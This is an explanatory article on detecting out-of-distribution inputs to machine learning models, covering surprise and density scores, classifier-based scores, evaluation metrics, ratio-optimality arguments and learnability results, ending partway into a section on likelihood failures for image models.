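# Detecting out-of-context inputs to machine learning models by prediction surprise

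## How a model's surprise can flag an input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing when a machine learning model receives an input unlike its training data. It is a branch of anomaly detection, an older subject in statistics, and engineers use it to check models whose answers they rely on, for instance in hospitals or cars. One method is to train a model on normal inputs and measure how badly it predicts a new one. This measure is usually called surprise, and the higher it is, the stronger the reason to flag the input. "Out-of-context" here describes an input that does not fit what the model has learned to expect. This sense is unrelated to out-of-context reasoning, in which a language model uses facts from its training that are not in its prompt.

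Classifiers need a check for out-of-context inputs because they return a label even when none fits. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into everyday categories, many of them animals, can answer only with one of those categories. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested two such networks on 100 microscope images, which fit none of the categories. The most common label covered 15% of the images for one network and 12% for the other, and the remaining labels were spread across many unrelated classes. For photographs of dogs and cars, about 90% of the labels were in the right group. Anyone who saw all 100 microscope labels together would notice that something was wrong, but a user who submits one image gets only one label and can't tell from it that it is meaningless.

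Hospitals can have the same problem, because staff tag X-rays by hand and can file a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) ran a widely used chest X-ray classifier, CheXnet, on three collections of X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts. They report that it classified every image as lung disease, which is partly because the classifier has no step for rejecting an image. They note that in a clinic that reads urgent scans first, a false finding in a knee X-ray can make a patient with a collapsed lung wait longer.

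### From a score to a decision

The remedy is to compute a second number alongside the label. *COMBOOD* (2026), which proposes one such number for image classifiers, describes the ideal as a function that returns 1 for an image from the training distribution and 0 for any other. In practice, an engineer fits a model to normal data and uses it to score each new input, with higher scores for less expected inputs. The engineer then scores a calibration set of normal inputs held back from the fitting and uses those scores to choose a threshold. The detector flags any input that scores above the threshold, and someone must decide beforehand what happens to flagged inputs.

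*A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (Hodge and Austin, 2004) recommends fitting the model to normal data alone when abnormal examples are too scarce or expensive to train a classifier on both. Collecting such examples from an aircraft engine, for instance, could mean damaging it deliberately. A classifier trained on known faults may also miss a new kind of fault, whereas a model of normal running can flag anything that falls outside it. However, the training data must cover the full range of normal behaviour, or the model will flag the missing kinds as faults.

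A stricter threshold accepts fewer out-of-context inputs but rejects more valid ones, and a phone app for architecture shows a similar tradeoff. MonuMAI assigns photographs of monuments to four styles found in Spain, but in more than four years its users have also sent it blurred pictures, ordinary buildings and deliberate tricks. The app originally rejected any image in which it found no architectural elements. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) replaced this rule with a chain of filters and compared the two on 6,354 images. The filters raised the share of accepted images that showed monuments in one of the four styles from 41% to 88%, but lowered the share of such images that the app accepted from 90% to 76%.

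The last filter in the chain scores each photograph by the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the four styles. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on monuments in known styles, so about one acceptable photograph in twenty fails this filter. Any other score with its threshold set this way would fail the same share, however good the score is. An app that received 1,000 acceptable photographs a day would flag about 50 of them.

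After flagging an input, the system can reject it, defer it to a person, or let it through and log it. Hodge and Austin match the response to the cause. A clerk can correct a typing error and an analyst can discard a faulty instrument reading, but a very tall person's height belongs in a population survey once somebody has checked the figure. A safety-critical system has to alert its operator immediately. A high surprise score does not establish that the input is harmful.

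Many systems do not try to detect unknown inputs. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys medical-imaging models that classify a scan by its similarity to stored examples, and only four of its 101 core studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs.

### Density, log-likelihood and surprise

A probabilistic model of inputs assigns a number p(x) to every possible input x. When the inputs are discrete, like words, p(x) is a probability. When they are continuous, p(x) is a density, which is high where the model concentrates probability and low where it puts little. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability of that region. A density can therefore exceed 1, as when a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and has density 2 throughout that range.

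The surprise of an input x, in the strict sense, is its negative log-likelihood, −log p(x). With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. One head from a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and a certain event has a surprise of 0. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprises of independent events add up, so ten heads in a row, which have a probability of 1/1024, have a surprise of 10 bits.

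A model's surprise at an input is a sign of trouble only if it is large compared with its surprise at normal inputs of the same size. Even an ordinary image can produce thousands of bits of surprise. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The model's surprise at unseen photographs from the same collection averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, meaning bits per number in the image. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 numbers, so the total surprise for an ordinary photograph averaged about 10,600 bits.

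The idea of using density as a safeguard is usually traced to Bishop's 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Companies hesitated to use neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important source of possible errors. Bishop described a way to quantify novelty, studied how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs, and tested it on a system that monitored the flow of oil through pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues cite this work for the rule that later researchers adopted, which is to fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to predict for any input whose density is too low. The rule makes sense because the predictor was probably trained on too few examples from that region to be reliable there.

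In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a density model to normal states in medical recordings and used departures from it to find epileptic seizures. Bishop used much the same method to decide when to distrust another model's output, whereas here the novel inputs were what the doctors were looking for. Both uses continue today and assume that unfamiliar inputs get low density, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that this assumption fails for some pairs of image collections.

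### Three ways to score a prediction

The most direct score is the negative log-likelihood of the whole input, −log p(x), which the detector compares with the threshold. This requires a model that can compute p(x) or a fair approximation to it, and many useful models cannot.

A less demanding method scores an input by its reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and a model's rebuilt version of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it is trained only on normal inputs, it should rebuild those well and others badly. *Chester* (Cohen, Bertin and Frappier, 2019) applies this method in a free tool that reads chest X-rays in a web browser. Its network learned to produce images that look like chest X-rays, so the rebuilt version of any other image is visibly different from the original. The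 tool does not diagnose an image if the error is too large, and it can mark in red the regions that caused the error.

The remaining score is prediction error, the difference between an observation and the model's prediction of it from context. The context is whatever surrounds the observation, such as the previous hour of sensor readings or the earlier words of a sentence. If the model assigns a probability to each possible outcome, the score can again be the surprise, −log p(x given the context).

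Reconstruction and context errors often take the form of a squared difference, which looks quite unlike a logarithm of a probability. Under one assumption they amount to the same score. Suppose the model predicts x̂ for an input x made of d numbers, and treats the difference in each number as independent Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ². The density of x is then

p(x) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

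where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + (d/2) · log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every input and 2σ² is a fixed positive number, so surprise is squared error, rescaled and shifted. Both scores therefore rank inputs in the same order, and any threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

If a model predicts that a thermometer will read 20 degrees, with a standard deviation (σ) of 2, a reading of 22 has a squared error of 4 and a reading of 26 has a squared error of 36. Dividing by 2σ², which is 8, gives 0.5 and 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the constant term adds about 1.6 to each. Squared error and surprise always rank readings in the same order when σ is fixed, but not when it varies. At an hour when σ is 6, the same 6-degree miss still has a squared error of 36 but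 contributes only 0.5 nats before the constant is added. Squared error alone therefore overstates how unusual a reading is when the data are naturally noisy.

An autoencoder computes x̂ from x itself, so the density in the formula is the density of x given its own code. This differs from p(x), the overall density of such inputs. An autoencoder that copied every input perfectly would have no reconstruction error even on very strange inputs, so the error couldn't flag them.

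### What makes an input unusual

An input can be anomalous on its own or only in its context. A card payment a hundred times larger than any other in the account is a point anomaly, because the amount alone is enough to identify it. A temperature of 30°C in a cold country is a contextual anomaly in January but normal in July, so detecting it requires a score that takes the date into account.

Two other terms describe how new data differ from the training data. Semantic shift introduces inputs of a kind for which the model has no label, such as a monument in a fifth style sent to an app that has labels for only four. In covariate shift, the kinds of input stay the same but their appearance changes. Ponde and colleagues compared street scenes from India and Turkey, which differ in vegetation, vehicles and road markings. They averaged a network's internal activations over Indian scenes and measured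 how far new images were from that average. Turkish scenes were consistently further from it than new Indian scenes, though cameras and framing may account for part of the gap because the two sets came from separate collections. When they compared sleeping cats with standing cats, the scores were nearly identical, so a difference that is obvious to a person may barely affect the network's activations.

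The terms overlap (a knee X-ray in a chest archive is both a point anomaly and a semantic shift), but a detector should respond differently to semantic and covariate shift. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues describe the usual view that a model should abstain when it has no suitable label, whereas covariate shift mainly tests how well the model generalises. A detector that rejects every image of a Turkish street may therefore reject images the model would have handled well.

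Still, covariate shift can harm a model's performance. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) compares two chest X-ray networks on detecting collapsed lungs, and their ranking reverses when the images come from another source. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where flagging images was useful. Their detector tended to flag chest X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, and they wondered whether the detector was at fault. As they tightened the cutoff step by step, fewer images remained, but the diagnostic model did better on them. This suggests that the score identified images the model diagnosed poorly.

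### Two figures for comparing detectors

Researchers mostly judge a score by two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. Ten made-up inputs are enough to compute both. Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Here the OOD input scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, all except 5 against 7 and 6 against 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squared error and its Gaussian surprise always have the same AUROC.

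FPR95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five such inputs, the threshold must accept all five, so it is 7. The detector also accepts the OOD inputs at 5 and 6, so FPR95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The name confuses people because "positive" here means an accepted input. A false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, while a false alarm is a normal input that it flags.

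The same ten scores give an AUROC of 0.92, which sounds good, and an FPR95 of 40%, which sounds poor. If the one normal input that scored 7 had scored 4.5, the AUROC would have been 1 and the FPR95 would have been 0. AUROC averages over all pairs, so a few high-scoring normal inputs lower it only slightly, whereas FPR95 depends on where the highest-scoring normal inputs fall. For the outermost filter in the monument app, Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 and an FPR95 of 9.7%.

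Both figures also depend on which datasets serve as the normal and OOD data. A common choice, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses as its example, is CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the OOD data. Wollek and colleagues took detectors that had done well on benchmarks and tested them on X-rays. Two that rely on the classifier's outputs reached AUROCs of only 0.67 to 0.79, while one that measures distance in the network's internal representation reached 0.97 to 0.99. A method that adds extra training tasks to the classifier scored 0.44 on X-rays of children's hands, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate the hands as more normal than the chest X-rays.

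## Which question each kind of score answers

The builder of a detector must first decide what it should catch. For a chest X-ray classifier, the targets could be misfiled pictures of knees, a disease missing from the training labels, or scans from a new machine. These inputs are unusual in different ways, so a score that ranks knees high may rank the new disease low. Some builders want to catch the inputs that the classifier will get wrong. That is a separate target, because a classifier can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on strange ones.

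### The best score is a ratio

Suppose the builder knew exactly how normal inputs and OOD inputs are distributed. Write p(x) for the density of normal inputs and p(x|OOD) for the density of OOD inputs. The best possible score would be their ratio:

r(x) = p(x|OOD) / p(x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, for any permitted rate of false alarms, flagging the inputs with the highest r(x) catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs.

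The proof builds the flagged set one small region of inputs at a time. Each region raises the false alarm rate in proportion to p(x) and the detection rate for OOD inputs in proportion to p(x|OOD), so r(x) is the detection rate gained per unit of false alarm rate. A builder who can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate should flag the regions with the highest ratio first and stop when the rate reaches 5%. If t is the ratio at that point, any other rule with the same false alarm rate leaves out some regions with a ratio above t and flags regions with a ratio below t instead. The two sets of regions add equally to the false alarm rate, so the swap can only lower the detection rate.

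Because this holds at every false alarm rate, r(x) also has the highest possible AUROC, and so does any score that ranks inputs in the same order. One such score is the probability that an input is OOD. If a share α of incoming inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD|x) = α·r(x) / (α·r(x) + 1 − α)

which rises whenever r(x) rises. The builder therefore needs α to state a probability but not to rank inputs.

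The surprise −log p(x) uses only the denominator of the ratio. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that this is enough if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, because p(x|OOD) is then a constant c wherever normal inputs occur, and r(x) = c/p(x). Ranking by the ratio is then the same as ranking by low density. Bishop had already shown that under this assumption the best decision rule is a threshold on density. Järve and colleagues extended the result to the whole ranking, and therefore to AUROC.

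Density can also give the ideal ranking when OOD inputs are not uniform, as long as the ratio depends only on p(x) and falls as p(x) rises. For example, if normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio rises and p(x) falls with distance from 0.

Prediction surprise stops working as a score when the OOD inputs lie to one side of the normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which normal data follow N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow N(2,1). Dividing the OOD density by the normal density gives r(x) = exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the ideal score is x. But surprise under a perfect model of the normal data rises with distance from 0. It is the same at −2 and 2, although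 r(2) is about 7.4 and r(−2) is about 0.0025.

Let n be a random normal value and o a random OOD value. The AUROC of ranking by x is the probability that o > n. The difference o − n is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). Under the perfect density model, o scores higher than n when o² > n², which happens when o − n and o + n have the same sign. These are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the perfect density model detects 52% of the OOD inputs, and ranking by x detects 64%.

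A density model that fits the normal data badly can rank inputs better than one that fits perfectly. Li and colleagues consider models of the form N(μ,1) and move μ from 0 towards minus infinity. The fit to the normal data gets steadily worse, but the model's ranking approaches the ranking by x. At μ = −2, the AUROC is already 0.921 to three decimal places. However, this model does better only because its mean happens to be shifted away from the OOD inputs. If the OOD inputs followed N(−2,1) instead, ranking by x would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the perfect density model would still have 0.855. Density is therefore a reasonable choice for a builder who doesn't know which side the OOD inputs will come from.

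### Density depends on the coordinates

Assuming that OOD inputs are uniform also means choosing coordinates, because inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates may not be uniform in another. For example, if squares have sides uniformly distributed between 1 and 3 metres, the density of side length is 0.5 throughout that range. The density of area for the same squares is 0.5/(2s) at side s, which falls from 0.25 for the smallest to 0.083 for the largest.

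Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. When an invertible function f converts x into z = f(x), the density changes according to

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching the scale lowers the density and squeezing it raises the density. (With several dimensions, the factor by which f changes volume replaces |f′(x)|.) They propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, the decision to call something an anomaly should not depend on how somebody recorded it. Density scores violate this principle.

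The simplest case uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of ordinary data at or below x. The slope of F at x is the density p(x), so converting every x into z = F(x) gives a density of p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. For data from N(0,1), the values 0 and 3 have densities of about 0.399 and 0.004, a 90-fold difference. The conversion turns them into 0.5 and 0.9987, which both have density 1. It loses no information, since each z corresponds to exactly one x, but density no longer distinguishes one input from another. For inputs made of many numbers, applying the cumulative distribution function of each number given the earlier ones has the same effect.

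Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible conversion can do more than flatten the density. It can be chosen to make the density equal to any continuous score that stays above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Some networks are trained so that their representations follow a standard Gaussian, but knowing this distribution is therefore not enough to identify outliers by their density.

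These conversions are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. But they point out that cameras, image processing and resizing also transform the data, and that nobody chose those steps with anomaly detection in mind. They also construct a failure in ordinary pixel values, using an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones and even fewer of one dark grey. A perfect density model flags only the grey pixels, although a viewer would pick out the white ones as anomalies. The white pixels all have nearly the same colour values, whereas the black ones are spread over 1,000 times the volume, so the two groups have equal density.

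The ratio r(x) does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides its numerator and denominator by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh therefore prefer ratio methods, which require the builder to specify how anomalies are distributed. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not just a patch for density scores. In practice, p(x|OOD) is unknown, so ratio methods need a substitute for it.

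Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the known failures of density scores to models that estimate the density wrongly. Le Lan and Dinh trace the disagreement to an assumption that normal and OOD inputs never overlap. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give every OOD input a density of zero, but Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise on the images makes the density positive everywhere. Both groups agree that detection requires an assumption about which OOD inputs matter, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without one.

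### Scores taken from a classifier

Many detectors do without a density model and reuse the classifier that they protect. The classifier first turns an input into a representation e(x) and then into K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x), one for each label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The table gives four common scores, signed so that a higher value means a more suspicious input. Here μ_k is the average representation of the training inputs with label k, and C is the covariance matrix of the representations around those averages.

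| Score | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max_k p_k(x) | No label is far ahead of the others |
| Energy | −T · log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T) | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | min_k (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k) | The representation is far from every label's average |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance from e(x) to its m-th closest training representation | Few training inputs have similar representations |

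Maximum softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 10, 0 and 0 give the same probabilities as 4, −6 and −6, with a top probability of 0.9999. Energy also depends on the logits' overall level. With the temperature T set to 1, it is about −10 for the first set and −4 for the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the score for this reason in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number from SVHN have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six OOD collections, using energy instead of maximum softmax probability lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for images of textures.

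Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, but ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to all the logits of an input shifts its energy by that amount but leaves its probabilities and the training loss unchanged. So even if trained networks tend to give normal inputs low energy, the loss does not require it.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation is from the nearest label's average, giving less weight to directions in which normal data vary a lot. A displacement of 2 adds 1 to the score along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along a direction with variance 0.25. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, the score is the surprise under a Gaussian centred on that average, so it is a density score computed on the representation. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that the data are Gaussian. Järve and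 colleagues regard energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance as substitutes for density, and they tested a density model fitted directly to a classifier's representations.

### How classifier scores fail

The two distance scores measure whether an input's representation is unusual, and the two logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Li and colleagues object that none of these scores measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their experiments look for inputs where the answers to these three questions differ.

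In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The task had not required it to learn what separates dogs from cats, and its representations of the two almost entirely overlapped. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. A better distance formula could not have helped much, because the representations lacked the information needed to distinguish dogs from cats.

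Li and colleagues estimated how much information larger networks discard by comparing real detectors with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the representations of both normal and OOD images. Real detectors never have both kinds of image to train on. The comparison used four ImageNet-trained networks and three OOD collections: Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from categories outside the usual ImageNet labels. Even the oracle could not fully separate normal images from OOD images in the harder collections. They call its remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might extract more information than a linear one.

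The detectors did worse than the oracle, so they were also failing to use information that the representations contained. This was mainly because Mahalanobis distance adds up all the directions in the representation, while only a few help to identify a given kind of OOD input. Using the OOD images to choose how many principal components (the main directions of variation) to keep raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one network, however, keeping the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse. An engineer with only normal data cannot tell which directions to keep.

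The logit scores can fail when a normal input is ambiguous or when an OOD input gets a confident label. Some ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they contain several labelled objects, and when Li and colleagues tried to separate these from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. On pictures of stripes, which are OOD inputs, all the logit scores performed close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three OOD collections, FPR95 averaged 66.5% for maximum softmax probability and over 60% for energy and two similar scores. Larger networks did better, but the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD was still 56% for ViT-G/14, the largest they tested, compared with 83% for ResNet-18, a small network.

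The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues tested logit scores on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and is 96% accurate on normal data. The scores had an FPR95 of about 95% on sentence pairs from SNLI, about the same as random guessing. SNLI sets the same task using sentences from image captions, so a model that handles captions well doesn't need to reject these pairs. The scores also missed 83% to 88% of the pairs from QNLI, which is a more serious failure because QNLI sets a different task, based on question answering.

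### Attempts to repair the scores

One popular remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a collection of outliers as well as on normal data. A second term in the training loss encourages the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the labels when the input is an outlier. When Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved for most collections with unfamiliar kinds of object, but not for MNIST, whose handwritten digits look little like the outliers used in training.

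The training also lowered accuracy under covariate shift, by more than 10% on images with blur, noise or a different source. A classifier trained to give low confidence to a wide range of unfamiliar images may also give low confidence to a blurred photo of a cat. Liu and colleagues had better results with their own version, which trains the network to give outliers high energy. It cut the average FPR95 on their six collections to 3.3%. They report similar accuracy on normal images, but that doesn't measure whether the network has become worse at handling covariate shift.

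Another option is to add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They also tested a method that measures uncertainty about the network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulate, so detection got worse with more training data.

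A more accurate p(x) does not supply the missing p(x|OOD), and density models had the problem that the Gaussian example predicts. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian for each label to the representations of ImageNet photographs, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance. As they gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the model's fit to the normal data steadily worsened, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. They also trained density models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models that fitted worst detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

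Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap between detectors and an oracle in 19 test settings drawn from seven datasets. The oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples, reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to normal data alone matched it. Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One detector scored only 0.326 at picking out memos in a document collection, far below chance, because the training data had included memos and the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After retraining without the memos, it scored 0.911. Across four types of document tested this way, detectors fitted to normal data scored between 0.82 and 0.94, which is useful even though the oracle scored at least 0.96.

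### What normal data alone cannot settle

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could be guaranteed to succeed with normal data alone. In their setting, an algorithm uses labelled normal examples to choose a rule from a fixed set. That rule is then tested on a mixture of normal and OOD inputs in unknown proportions. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with its own normal and OOD distributions. Detection is "learnable" for that collection if, as the number of examples grows, a single algorithm approaches the lowest error that any rule in the set could achieve in every situation.

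They prove that detection is not learnable when the collection includes every possible situation, unless the set of rules is trivial, because normal and OOD inputs can overlap. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best rule is to accept everything, with an error rate of 10%. If 90% are OOD, the best rule is to flag everything. The training data look the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot use them to choose the right rule.

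Ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that it remains impossible across all non-overlapping situations if three conditions hold:

- for every input, at least one of the available rules would flag it;
- the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way;
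- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

Given examples of two groups, an algorithm can normally learn to distinguish them if its hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. Here the algorithm has examples of only one group, and the OOD inputs could lie in any gap between those examples. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so choosing one is not the only difficulty.

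These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every situation in a very broad collection, but a detector may still work in a particular hospital or factory. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for non-overlapping situations when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition in principle, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible images even at CIFAR-10's small size, so the result offers little practical reassurance. A more useful result is that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds, given enough data, if OOD inputs are at least a fixed distance from normal ones, the inputs occupy a bounded region, and the normal labels are themselves learnable. Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable when OOD inputs closely resemble normal ones.

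Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed differ from one situation to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between normal and OOD inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, whatever rules the algorithm may use. Detection becomes learnable with any one of several further assumptions, such as that there is a minimum gap between normal and OOD inputs, that one of the two distributions has a density that cannot change abruptly, or that the normal inputs have a density and fill a convex region (one without holes or dents).

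The basic algorithm accepts a point only if the assumptions and the training examples together rule out its being OOD. If there is a known gap of size τ between in-distribution and OOD points, the algorithm accepts every point within τ of a training example. This makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with a threshold of τ. Knowing the gap lets the builder set this threshold without OOD examples.

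### What the builder can supply

The builder can supply such knowledge by providing examples of likely OOD inputs or by choosing the representation. *AP-OOD* (2026) proposes a detector that can use examples of outliers when they exist. It notes that such examples can improve the boundary but that fully representative ones are hard to find. For text, researchers often use a large and varied web collection as a stand-in. A factory can record plenty of sound from healthy machines but may have no comparable collection of other sounds. The hospital that wants to catch misfiled X-rays, however, can gather pictures of knees and hands from its own archive.

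A suitable representation can create the gap that the theorems require. Garov and Chaudhuri expect a gap when OOD inputs differ in kind or style, or when a suitably trained network represents the inputs. Such a gap would explain why distance in the representation worked so well in the X-ray tests by Wollek and colleagues. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no such gap between cats and dogs.

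A network trained on a wider range of images is more likely to have learned the relevant differences. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that broad pretraining generally improved detection. AUROC rose sharply for the networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection, while their accuracy on normal images barely changed. That collection includes the categories in ImageNet-OOD, so these networks had already been trained on the categories that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

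The representation also determines which differences between inputs affect the score. Li and colleagues imagine normal data made up of 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common and a density model learns the frequency of each breed, it will assign any given dog about 100 times less probability than any given cat, which adds about 6.6 bits of surprise. That difference does not help detect other species. A model that recorded only "dog" or "cat" would remove it, but could not detect a new breed.

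## Scoring inputs by likelihood, and why unfamiliar images can look ordinary

A density model of the raw pixel values is enough to score an image by its surprise, −log p(x), without labels or a classifier. Autoregressive models and normalizing flows compute p(x) exactly, and variational autoencoders give a bound on it.

### How a model computes a likelihood

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts the values in an image one at a time, each from the values before it. The chain rule of probability then gives

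p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(x_d|x₁, …, x_{d−1})

so the surprise of the image is the sum of the surprises of its d values. A model that had learned nothing and gave all 256 brightness levels equal probability would score every image at 8 bits per dimension. In a smooth image each pixel is close to its neighbours, so a trained model predicts most values well and the sum stays small.

A normalizing flow uses an invertible function f to convert the image into a vector z of the same length. Training shapes f so that the converted images roughly follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, whose density p_z has a known formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

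log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales volume around x. For example, if f(x) = 2x, then f maps x = 0.5 to z = 1, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.242. The function doubles lengths, so the density at x is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484.

Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, so flows such as Glow use layers whose determinants are quick to compute. An affine coupling layer splits its input in two and copies one half unchanged. It uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half, then applies them. The layer is invertible because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the copied half, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

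A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as the product of a hidden code z. Computing p(x) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is impractical. The VAE therefore trains a second network, the encoder, to propose a distribution q(z|x) of codes that could have produced the image. This gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the proposed codes rebuild the image. The second is a KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The bound can be too low but never too high, so a VAE can overstate an image's surprise but cannot understate it. Generative adversarial networks cannot be used for this purpose because they give no likelihood, as Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution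 Detection by Modeling Representations*.

### House numbers that score as more ordinary than photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether these likelihoods could pick out unfamiliar images. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, but the house numbers averaged only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so a house number was on average about 3,300 bits less surprising than an unseen CIFAR-10 photograph.

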